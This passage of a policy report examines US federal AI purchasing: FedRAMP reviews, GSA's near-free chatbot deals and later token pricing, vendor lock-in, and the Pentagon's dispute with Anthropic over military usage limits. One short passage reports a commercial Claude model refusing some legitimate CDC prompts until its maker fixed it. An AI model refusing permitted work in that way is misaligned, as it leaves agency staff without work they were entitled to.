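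After staff cuts, FedRAMP had only 20 people in July 2025 and about half the budget it had expected for the year (FedRAMP, 2025). With so few reviewers, it was sensible to handle a few widely wanted chatbots first, since this would give many federal workers a secure tool. When GSA announced the track, it acknowledged that "this intense focus will impact the timelines of other ongoing projects" at FedRAMP.

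FedRAMP approved 144 services in fiscal year 2025, up from 49 in fiscal year 2024 (FedScoop, 2025). Defenders of the AI track can also argue that if the whole marketplace was growing that fast, a few months' priority for three products did limited harm to the others. But the AI track and the 20x process explain little of the increase. Only 13 of the 144 approvals came through 20x, and the other 131 were Rev5 approvals, mostly a result of the drive to clear the backlog.

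The stronger argument for 20x is that it lowers the cost of entry. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) described it as simpler, easier and cheaper for vendors, though GSA gave no figures. Dropping the sponsor requirement saves vendors money whatever the rest of the process costs. The number of applicants also supports the argument. FedRAMP received nearly 30 requests for a 20x listing in July 2026, the first month it accepted them, compared with 77 new Rev5 vendors in process during all of fiscal year 2025.

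A cheaper route helps newcomers most if it opens to everyone at the same time. FedRAMP had hoped to open 20x to the public by the end of March 2026, but it opened Low and Moderate five months late. Each month of delay lengthened the lead of the vendors already inside, though there is no sign that FedRAMP intended this. Assessors in the Moderate pilot told FedRAMP that they were unsure how deeply to examine a vendor's systems, and opening earlier would have meant approving more products before FedRAMP had settled how to test them.

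### What the government asked for in return

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all wanted approval that only the government could give, so it was a good time for the government to ask for conditions. In 2024 FedRAMP asked applicants for public links to model cards, documents describing what an AI model is for and where it falls short. It also ruled that vendors could train general AI on government data only if the agency opted in. The model cards were a modest demand because FedRAMP meant to use them to check that a product was the kind of AI it claimed to be, not to judge how well it worked.

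The 2025 criteria kept a rule that anything a model learned from a customer's data had to stay with that customer unless the customer agreed otherwise. They did not require model cards or address the reporting of chatbot misbehavior. Most of the other conditions covered conveniences for large buyers, such as user accounts and analytics, or required proof that agencies wanted the product.

FedRAMP's reviewers check whether government data is secure. Brian Conrad, its former acting director, told FedScoop that for an accounting system "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two." The 2024 draft made each agency responsible for judging whether an AI service worked well enough for its purposes. An agency that wants incident reports or tests of updated models has to negotiate them in its own contract, usually after the vendor has the FedRAMP approval it needed.

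## The one-dollar AI deals and the prices that replaced them, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, while FedRAMP was deciding which chatbots to review first, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered federal agencies about a year of access to its chatbot for a dollar or less. They made the offers through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates government-wide deals directly with technology companies. A little over a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic began charging agencies by usage, at a discount, while Google kept its price at 47 cents.

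### The offers of August 2025

OpenAI moved first, on August 6. GSA (2025) announced that executive branch agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1 per agency for a year. The usual price was about $60 per user a month, with a minimum of 150 users, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 employees would have paid about $720,000 a year. Agencies could also buy extra credits for OpenAI's advanced models, or support packages priced by the number of users, through Carahsoft, a distributor that sells software to the government.

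Six days later Anthropic matched the one-dollar price and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. GSA (2025) said agencies would get Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government (which can handle data at FedRAMP's High level), technical help with building Claude into their work, and Anthropic's "frontier models". The purchase guide, Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, repeated the promise of frontier models but limited access to Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's small and mid-sized models. Anthropic said defense contractors and state and local governments still paid standard prices.

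Google followed on August 21 with Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency. According to GSA (2025), the package included Google's models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, and software that lets employees build their own AI agents. xAI later offered its products for 42 cents and Perplexity for 25 cents, both until March 2027.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA's 2025 announcement gave the price as $1 per agency, and Carahsoft, which took the orders, priced the offer per organization. But in August 2026 GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed Claude at "$1 per User", next to ChatGPT at "$1 per Agency". *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) took the per-user price from a GSA website update, and Anthropic's help pages call it a "$1/month" offer. Carahsoft's ordering terms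 are the better evidence, so the price was almost certainly $1 per agency. The difference hardly matters, because even at $1 per user, a department of 80,000 people would have paid $80,000 for software that would cost it more than $50 million a year at ChatGPT's usual price.

### The prices that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their one-dollar prices with token-based pricing. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

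GSA (2026) announced OpenAI's new terms on September 10. From October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the usual price for tokens, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. The deal is also open to state, local and tribal governments. Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026) reports that OpenAI waived a $15 monthly license fee per user and said the offer would reach about 23 million people.

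Anthropic's dollar offer was originally due to end on August 10, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. The end date moved to September 30 and then to October 31. On October 27 GSA announced a successor with a 40 percent discount on tokens and no minimum purchase, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported. GSA's *Buy SI* page gives the end date as January 2029. (GSA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".)

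Google has not moved to token pricing. It extended its 47-cent offer from September 30 to November 15, and two days after that deadline, GSA's website showed a second extension, to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price from August 2025 | $1 per agency | $1 per agency | $0.47 per agency |
| End of that price | September 30, 2026 | October 31, 2026 | February 28, 2027 |
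| Price afterwards | 50% off tokens to December 2028 | 40% off tokens to January 2029 | Per user, amount not announced |
| Minimum purchase afterwards | None | None | Not announced |
| Price protection | Most-favored pricing | None announced | None announced |
| Usage data for GSA | Required | None announced | None announced |

The last two entries for OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a post on a small blog that compares GSA's press release with the summary on its OneGov page. The summary lists most-favored pricing, a duty to give GSA data on use and savings, and a review after one year, none of which are in the press release. GSA does not appear to have announced similar terms for Anthropic or Google, though their contracts may contain some.

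Under most-favored pricing, a seller usually promises not to give comparable customers a better price, which limits the premium it can charge customers who are locked in. The rule that tied JEDI's prices to Amazon's or Microsoft's public ones would have worked in much the same way. Agencies still face general price increases, so if OpenAI raises its usual price by 30 percent, an agency's price rises by 30 percent too. The bill also depends on how many tokens a task takes, and a newer model that reasons at greater length may need several times as many.

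The requirement to report usage could help the government at the next renewal by supplying the kind of data that GAO found agencies may lack for bundled software. If GSA receives good data and shares it, an agency could see in 2028 which offices rely on ChatGPT and which barely use it.

### Budgeting for tokens

During the dollar year, an agency paid nothing extra for another question to the chatbot, but now every question adds to the bill, and a small number of people can account for much of it. An invented agency with 1,000 employees who each use $10 of tokens a month at the usual price would pay $60,000 a year with OpenAI's discount. If 50 of those employees started using the model to write software, and each used $200 a month at the usual price, the bill would nearly double to $117,000, and those 50 people would account for just over half of it. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, has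 warned businesses about this effect, FedScoop reported. The research firm Gartner says vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens.

Vendors have responded with spending limits. OpenAI promises agencies usage estimates and spending controls. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government*, agencies can buy usage in fixed amounts with a hard cap and track it by user. But if an agency reaches its cap in July, employees may have to do without the tool until the new fiscal year starts in October.

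However, token pricing without a minimum makes it cheaper to keep a second vendor. In the Microsoft case, an agency that kept its old security tools during the free year had to pay for products it barely used. With token pricing, an agency that has contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic pays nothing for the one it isn't using. It can move work between them one task at a time and go back if the results are poor. It must still authorize both products and train people to use them.

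### A free trial, then a bill?

GSA has described the two sets of prices as steps in a plan. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, said that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition" and that paying for use was the next logical step. When Anthropic matched OpenAI's price, Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described both offers as bets on later, profitable contracts.

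The deals follow the same pattern as Microsoft's 2021 offer of free security upgrades, with about a year of almost free use, help getting staff started, and then a bill. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran the Federal Acquisition Service in 2025, said at the start that no agency would have to renew, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1*. OpenAI's subscriptions also did not renew automatically. These terms give agencies some protection, but Microsoft's customers were also free to leave, and every Defense Department customer that took the offer reportedly stayed.

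Agencies have more choice than they did in 2021, when one company offered an upgrade to software they already used. Several companies offered competing chatbots in 2025, and in the fall of 2026 an agency that disliked OpenAI's new price could still get Gemini for 47 cents or xAI's Grok for 42 cents.

Extending those offers for short periods puts much less pressure on OpenAI's price than a long commitment would. Suppose the agency with the $117,000 bill would have to spend $100,000 on approvals, retraining and rebuilt tools to move from ChatGPT to an equally good Gemini. In late November 2026 Google's price had three months left, so moving would save about $29,000 before Google began charging per user, and the agency should stay. If Google guaranteed the 47 cents for three years, moving would save $351,000 and the agency should switch.

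GSA does not appear to have published how many agencies placed paid orders after the dollar deals ended, and the new prices have been in force for only a few weeks. It is still unknown whether agencies behaved like the Pentagon offices that all renewed G5.

Microsoft's OneGov deal comes closest to repeating 2021, when the company gave away upgrades from G3 to G5 licenses after the SolarWinds breach. According to GSA's list, the deal includes 70 percent off the same upgrade and a free first year of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

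### Warnings about dependence

A GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026) that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer people may use them. OpenAI claimed over a million ChatGPT users, but that total included users in state and local governments.

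FedScoop published the article a month before the three main offers were due to end. GSA did not answer its questions about renewal, and the article quotes no agency that called itself dependent. The warning came mainly from Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar who had also criticized Microsoft's free upgrades. Tillipman accepts that the deals may not create much technical lock-in but worries about behavior, because employees build up projects and habits in one chatbot and find it a nuisance to start again elsewhere. At a webinar that August, Tillipman said, "Most people just stay with whatever it is."

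Employees may also turn to unapproved chatbots if their agency takes one away. A Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop found that 27 percent of government professionals already use AI tools their organizations have not approved. This makes it riskier to cancel a product without a replacement. It also suggests that many employees are willing to use more than one chatbot, which should make it easier to replace one approved product with another.

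Tillipman predicted in a March 2026 paper that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". So far the new terms look better than this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic gave discounts of 40 to 50 percent with no minimum purchase, and OpenAI accepted limits on its pricing and a duty to share data. One likely reason is that GSA was negotiating for everyone, including agencies that had not chosen a chatbot and millions of state and local employees. A vendor that wants those customers has to offer a good price to the ones it already has. An agency that negotiates alone, with its staff already using one product, has less leverage.

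The better terms mostly concern money. The public summaries of OpenAI's deal cover price, training, usage and the protection of agency data, but not whether agencies are notified when a model misbehaves or get time to test an updated model before staff receive it. If agencies have such rights, those rights come from GSA's standard AI terms, which the deal incorporates.

In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that vendors would probably justify their renewal prices by showing each agency's usage and the cost of serving it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead took a percentage off the prices they charge everyone else. This is simpler, but the government can't tell from the discount how far above or below cost it is paying.

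### The health department's award to Anthropic

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave all its employees access to Claude in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic's one-dollar deal ended, HHS gave notice that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source award. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS called this a limited award to continue services while it prepared a competition.

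HHS gave continuity as its reason. It wrote that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis, because "the capability is specific to one provider". The department had defined the requirement as continuing its existing Claude deployment, and only Anthropic makes Claude.

The HHS notice is weak evidence of high switching costs. In the passages FedScoop quotes, HHS does not argue that switching would cost too much or take too long. NAVSEA made that argument when it bought from Microsoft without competition. HHS may have found switching expensive, its employees may have liked Claude, or officials may have run out of time to arrange anything else.

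Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude, and that if switching was now too expensive, the department had negotiated badly. Tillipman added that the listed functions were ordinary chatbot services, which makes it hard to argue that only one company could supply them. That criticism seems right. OpenAI and Google could have bid if HHS had asked for a tool to draft and summarize documents, but it asked to continue using Claude, which ruled them out before any comparison. NAVSEA did something similar when it asked other cloud companies whether they could support its current configuration.

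A short bridge award may still have been sensible. GSA did not announce Anthropic's new government-wide price until eight days after the notice, so on October 19 HHS had to plan for the offer to end without a replacement. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, wrote that the award was meant to keep Claude running for the department's workforce. FedScoop was more cautious, because the notice does not identify the agreements it would continue. But HHS knew from the beginning that the dollar price would expire, and it had ten months between the rollout and the notice to hold a competition.

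Earlier in 2026, the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, started moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The move shows that officials thought they could replace Claude once they had a strong enough reason. FedScoop doesn't report how long the work took or whether the FDA has finished, so it is unclear how much money or work the switch required. The ban evidently did not end the use of Claude elsewhere in HHS, because the department was asking to continue it in October.

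The planned competition will be a better test. HHS intends to choose several vendors for a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement that lets its offices order as needed. Officials comparing bids will have to decide whether to count the cost of moving employees off Claude, the same question GSA faced with mainframes.

### Counting savings and contracts

In September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain the calculation in its announcement. Agencies paid a dollar or less for these products, so to reach a figure that large, GSA probably counted what the same access would have cost at normal prices.

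Savings against a list price overstate the benefit when the buyer would not have paid that price. The agency with 1,000 employees saves $719,999 on paper if it takes ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. If it would otherwise have bought the minimum of 150 licenses for a trial, at $108,000 a year, its real saving is about $108,000. If it would have bought nothing, it saves nothing, although its staff get a year's use of the tool almost free. The calculation also leaves out later bills, which are larger if the cheap year made the product harder to give up.

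Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) shows that federal AI contracting has grown rapidly and is extremely concentrated in the Pentagon. The Pentagon had 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9 percent of their potential value, meaning what they would be worth if agencies used them fully, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which summarizes the analysis. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $4.6 billion in 2024 to $91.8 billion in 2026, but agencies had committed only $7.2 billion. The 424 contracts outside the Pentagon had a potential value of about $1 billion, less than the $1.4 billion that GSA says its AI deals saved.

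Few agencies appear in the data at all. Of 441 federal agencies, only 28 had AI contracts in 2026, up from 23 two years earlier and 17 in 2022. Gregory Dawson, one of the authors of the 2026 analysis, thinks the government is "still in the experimental phase of AI", in a summary by Morrow (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*

These figures show who is buying AI, but much less about which vendors agencies depend on. Two industry categories, professional services and information, account for 98 percent of federal AI spending, but they include firms ranging from consultants to software companies. An earlier Brookings analysis counted vendors and found a fragmented market. The number of firms with several awards had grown from 62 to 72, and only three firms had won four or more new contracts. Many of those vendors worked for a single agency in a narrow field. But a contract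 count could miss dependence on a single model, because ten consulting firms that build their tools on the same model would appear as ten separate suppliers.

The dollar deals barely register in spending data, because a price near zero keeps spending near zero however much people use the product. If all 120 orders had been for chatbots at a dollar or less, they would have cost the government at most $120 in total. Judged by spending, an agency that pays $500,000 for an image-analysis system with 20 users looks far more dependent on AI than one that pays a dollar for a chatbot that 5,000 people use every morning, though the second agency might have more trouble if its vendor left.

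The inventories that agencies publish of how they use AI can fill part of the gap. HHS's inventory for 2025 included uses of Claude, which would hardly show up in its accounts. But an inventory can list a tool that five people tried alongside one that a whole department needs. It may also be unclear what need a tool was meant to meet. GAO found that in some cases companies brought AI to agencies that had stated no specific requirement for it, which leaves an agency with no original specification to compare a rival against.

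The move to token pricing will distort the spending data in the other direction. OpenAI's new prices took effect on October 1, the first day of fiscal year 2027, and Anthropic's dollar price ended a month later. Federal spending with both companies will probably jump that year even if employees use ChatGPT and Claude no more than before. Google's share will look tiny until at least March, no matter how many people use Gemini.

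## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the conditions of use

The order that pushed the Food and Drug Administration to start replacing Claude in early 2026 resulted from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. Until the dispute, Claude had been the only AI model of its kind that staff could use on classified networks. If being first lets a vendor set safety conditions, Anthropic should have been able to set them in February 2026.

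### How Claude got there first

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic delivered the model through other companies' platforms, so it did not have to build classified data centers like those AWS had built for the CIA.

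One of those platforms was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and recommends targets. Google was the main contractor on the underlying project until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and Palantir took over. Toh and Mullins point out that although taxpayers paid to develop Maven, Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The military's use of Claude in Maven therefore depended on an agreement between Anthropic and Palantir as well as on the military's own contracts.

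In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for uses such as combat, intelligence and logistics. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to brief officials on their models, run simulated crises with them, and forecast the risks of upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products.

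The four contracts were similar, but Anthropic already had a model on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later acknowledged that the company had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its rivals had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Microsoft's consultants had done similar work at other agencies in 2021.

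### Two limits and an ultimatum

By January 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for the military considerably. Its usage policy let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

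The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini.

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael worried that the software might stop working in the next fight. He described a "whoa moment" in which the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they might depend on one supplier. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every AI contract within 180 days.

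Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, and force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

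Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had justified it, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, but no deal followed. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about the start of September.

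### Who should decide

Pentagon officials argued that the law and elected leaders, not a contractor's terms of service, should decide how the military fights. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as saying the military could not leave its rules "in the hands of one private company". Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say in Anthropic's usage policy.

Officials also thought the limits could be dangerous in practice. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander under attack may not have time for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, did not accuse Anthropic of planning sabotage, but he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational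 uncertainty whenever the vendor of a critical AI product reserves control over lawful uses of it.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also suggested that the bans were unnecessary, because the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. And any buyer can insist on a product that meets its needs, as Schneier on Security argued in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026).

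Anthropic replied that Claude could not do these jobs safely. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the limits came from what his company knew about how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing military expertise. A model that usually identifies targets correctly may still make too many mistakes to attack safely without a person checking.

The company also thought that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because lawmakers had not written existing rules with AI in mind. For example, the law may allow an agency to read any one person's public posts. In the past, no agency had enough staff to read everyone's posts and compile a file on each person, so there was little need for a law against it.

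Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. According to Fortune (2026), he said the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

The two arguments conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could do so. It is a weaker reason to bar other companies from using Claude in their own defense work. The argument was strongest in January 2026, when Anthropic was the only company supplying such models on classified networks, so its terms applied to every classified use of them. The Pentagon had helped create that situation by taking so long to bring in a second supplier.

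When the military has several AI suppliers, one vendor's ban on a use limits only that vendor's product. That answers the complaint that a company is writing military policy, but it also means the ban changes what the military does only as long as no comparable rival will supply the military without the same ban.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. The older one, Section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, secretly plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued over both designations on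 March 9. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review exclusions under the 2018 law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, alter or stop a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model.

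Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Part of the reasoning was that the Pentagon had accepted the same two bans for two years without complaint. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hegseth did not make "any lawful use" a general policy until January. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, because he wrote in it that the risk had risen as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

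In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", meaning the war with Iran. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that under the 2018 law a supplier's motives do not matter. He added that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

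Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" required deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law, so both decisions can stand. Trump's ban on all federal use remains blocked, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

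Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

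### What each side could withhold

Anthropic could withhold less than Michael feared. It could not turn Claude off, and it could not tell whether anyone was breaking its rules because it could not see what military users asked. It could refuse to sign a new contract, stop sending engineers and withhold its next model. Withholding the model would have hurt most, because a model without updates soon falls behind its rivals. Amodei gave up the harshest use of this power when he offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

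Anthropic might not have been able to withdraw abruptly even if it had tried. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Hegseth's February 27 announcement also required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months.

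The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. Losing the business of other defense contractors would have cost the company far more. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but by then many contractors had begun to reassess their use of Claude.

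Any customer can take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also make it costly for a vendor's other customers to stay. Even a vendor whose product was hard to replace therefore had reason to give in.

The Pentagon's alternatives to Claude improved quickly. In mid-February a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Axios also reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level. OpenAI signed on February 27. By early May seven companies had accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to Claw Times, a small site relaying a Guardian report: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

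Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. They were willing to sign but not ready to replace Claude. As with the Pentagon's cloud contracts, signing more vendors helped new projects more than existing systems.

The Pentagon chose to leave Anthropic rather than accept its bans on two uses, even though Pentagon officials expected leaving to be very disruptive. The Pentagon said it wanted neither use, so the bans should have been almost no burden. By the usual switching-cost reasoning, it should have accepted them.

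One explanation is that officials saw leaving as protection against losing Claude in the middle of a war. Judge Lin's findings weaken this explanation because Anthropic could not reach into the Pentagon's systems. But a model can still refuse a request because of how the company trained it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Any vendor's model might do the same, though, so this risk calls for testing and a backup supplier, whichever company is the main one.

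The other explanation is that the Pentagon wanted to set a precedent. It can work around one vendor's ban on a use if other vendors allow that use, but not if every vendor bans it. Axios reported that an official called the fight a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. By banning the model its own staff preferred, the Pentagon showed the other vendors that it would drop a supplier despite the switching costs.

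Anthropic had outside options too. Public support helped push the Claude app to the top of Apple's App Store. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and the White House discussed working with the company. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The government returned to Anthropic within weeks of calling it a security threat because the company had something new to offer. Switching costs don't explain the return, since no agency had yet built anything on Mythos.

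### Taking Claude out

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the day of Trump's order, the government's personnel office blocked access, and the Treasury removed the models within about a week. The speed suggests that few of these agencies' essential tasks depended on Claude. But cutting off access is easier than replacing a tool, and the court record doesn't show what employees used instead or how well it worked.

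The military was slower. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two days later Reuters published interviews with staff, former officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, in an article carried by Air Force Times (2026).

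The first of the three obstacles they described was the work and time needed to switch. Parts of Maven used prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild some of its software. Developers would lose the AI agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that security certification for a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, while the phase-out allowed six.

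Quality was also a problem. One contractor called Claude "the best" and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Missing a better product does not alone show lock-in, because people would miss it even if switching took no money or effort.

Finally, some users expected the ban to end. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to move to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Waiting was reasonable for these users, but it makes the phase-out look harder than it was.

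Reuters' sources support a serious but limited claim about lock-in. They liked Claude and opposed the order, so they had reasons to exaggerate, and Reuters interviewed them only two weeks after the formal designation. But Saunders' estimate is plausible when compared with the Navy's much longer estimate for leaving Azure and the usual length of FedRAMP approvals.

By the fall it was unclear how far the military had replaced Claude. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that the military was relying more broadly on OpenAI's models but might not have found an adequate substitute for Claude. But the reports they link to about the difficulty of replacing it date from March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, while government lawyers in the California case argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Pentagon does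 not appear to have announced that it met its September deadline.

The Pentagon and Anthropic never agreed on terms for Claude on GenAI.mil, so staff who used the platform for everyday writing and research could get used to other companies' models without first giving up Claude. The Pentagon could therefore spread its general use of AI over several vendors while specialized systems on classified networks took longer to do the same.

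So the military was locked in for some tasks, but Hegseth could still order a switch because he set the policy while other people did the rebuilding. GSA was once in the same position with mainframes. If each office had decided for itself, most of the users Reuters interviewed would probably have kept Claude. Central control weakened the first vendor's hold, but the switch led to lost work and duplicated effort during a war, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

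### What the other vendors accepted

OpenAI says its agreement has limits much like Anthropic's. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-risk automated decisions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But it also allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI has published parts of the agreement, and Tillipman has analyzed how the two companies' terms differ.

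| | Terms Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any lawful use except two | Any lawful use |
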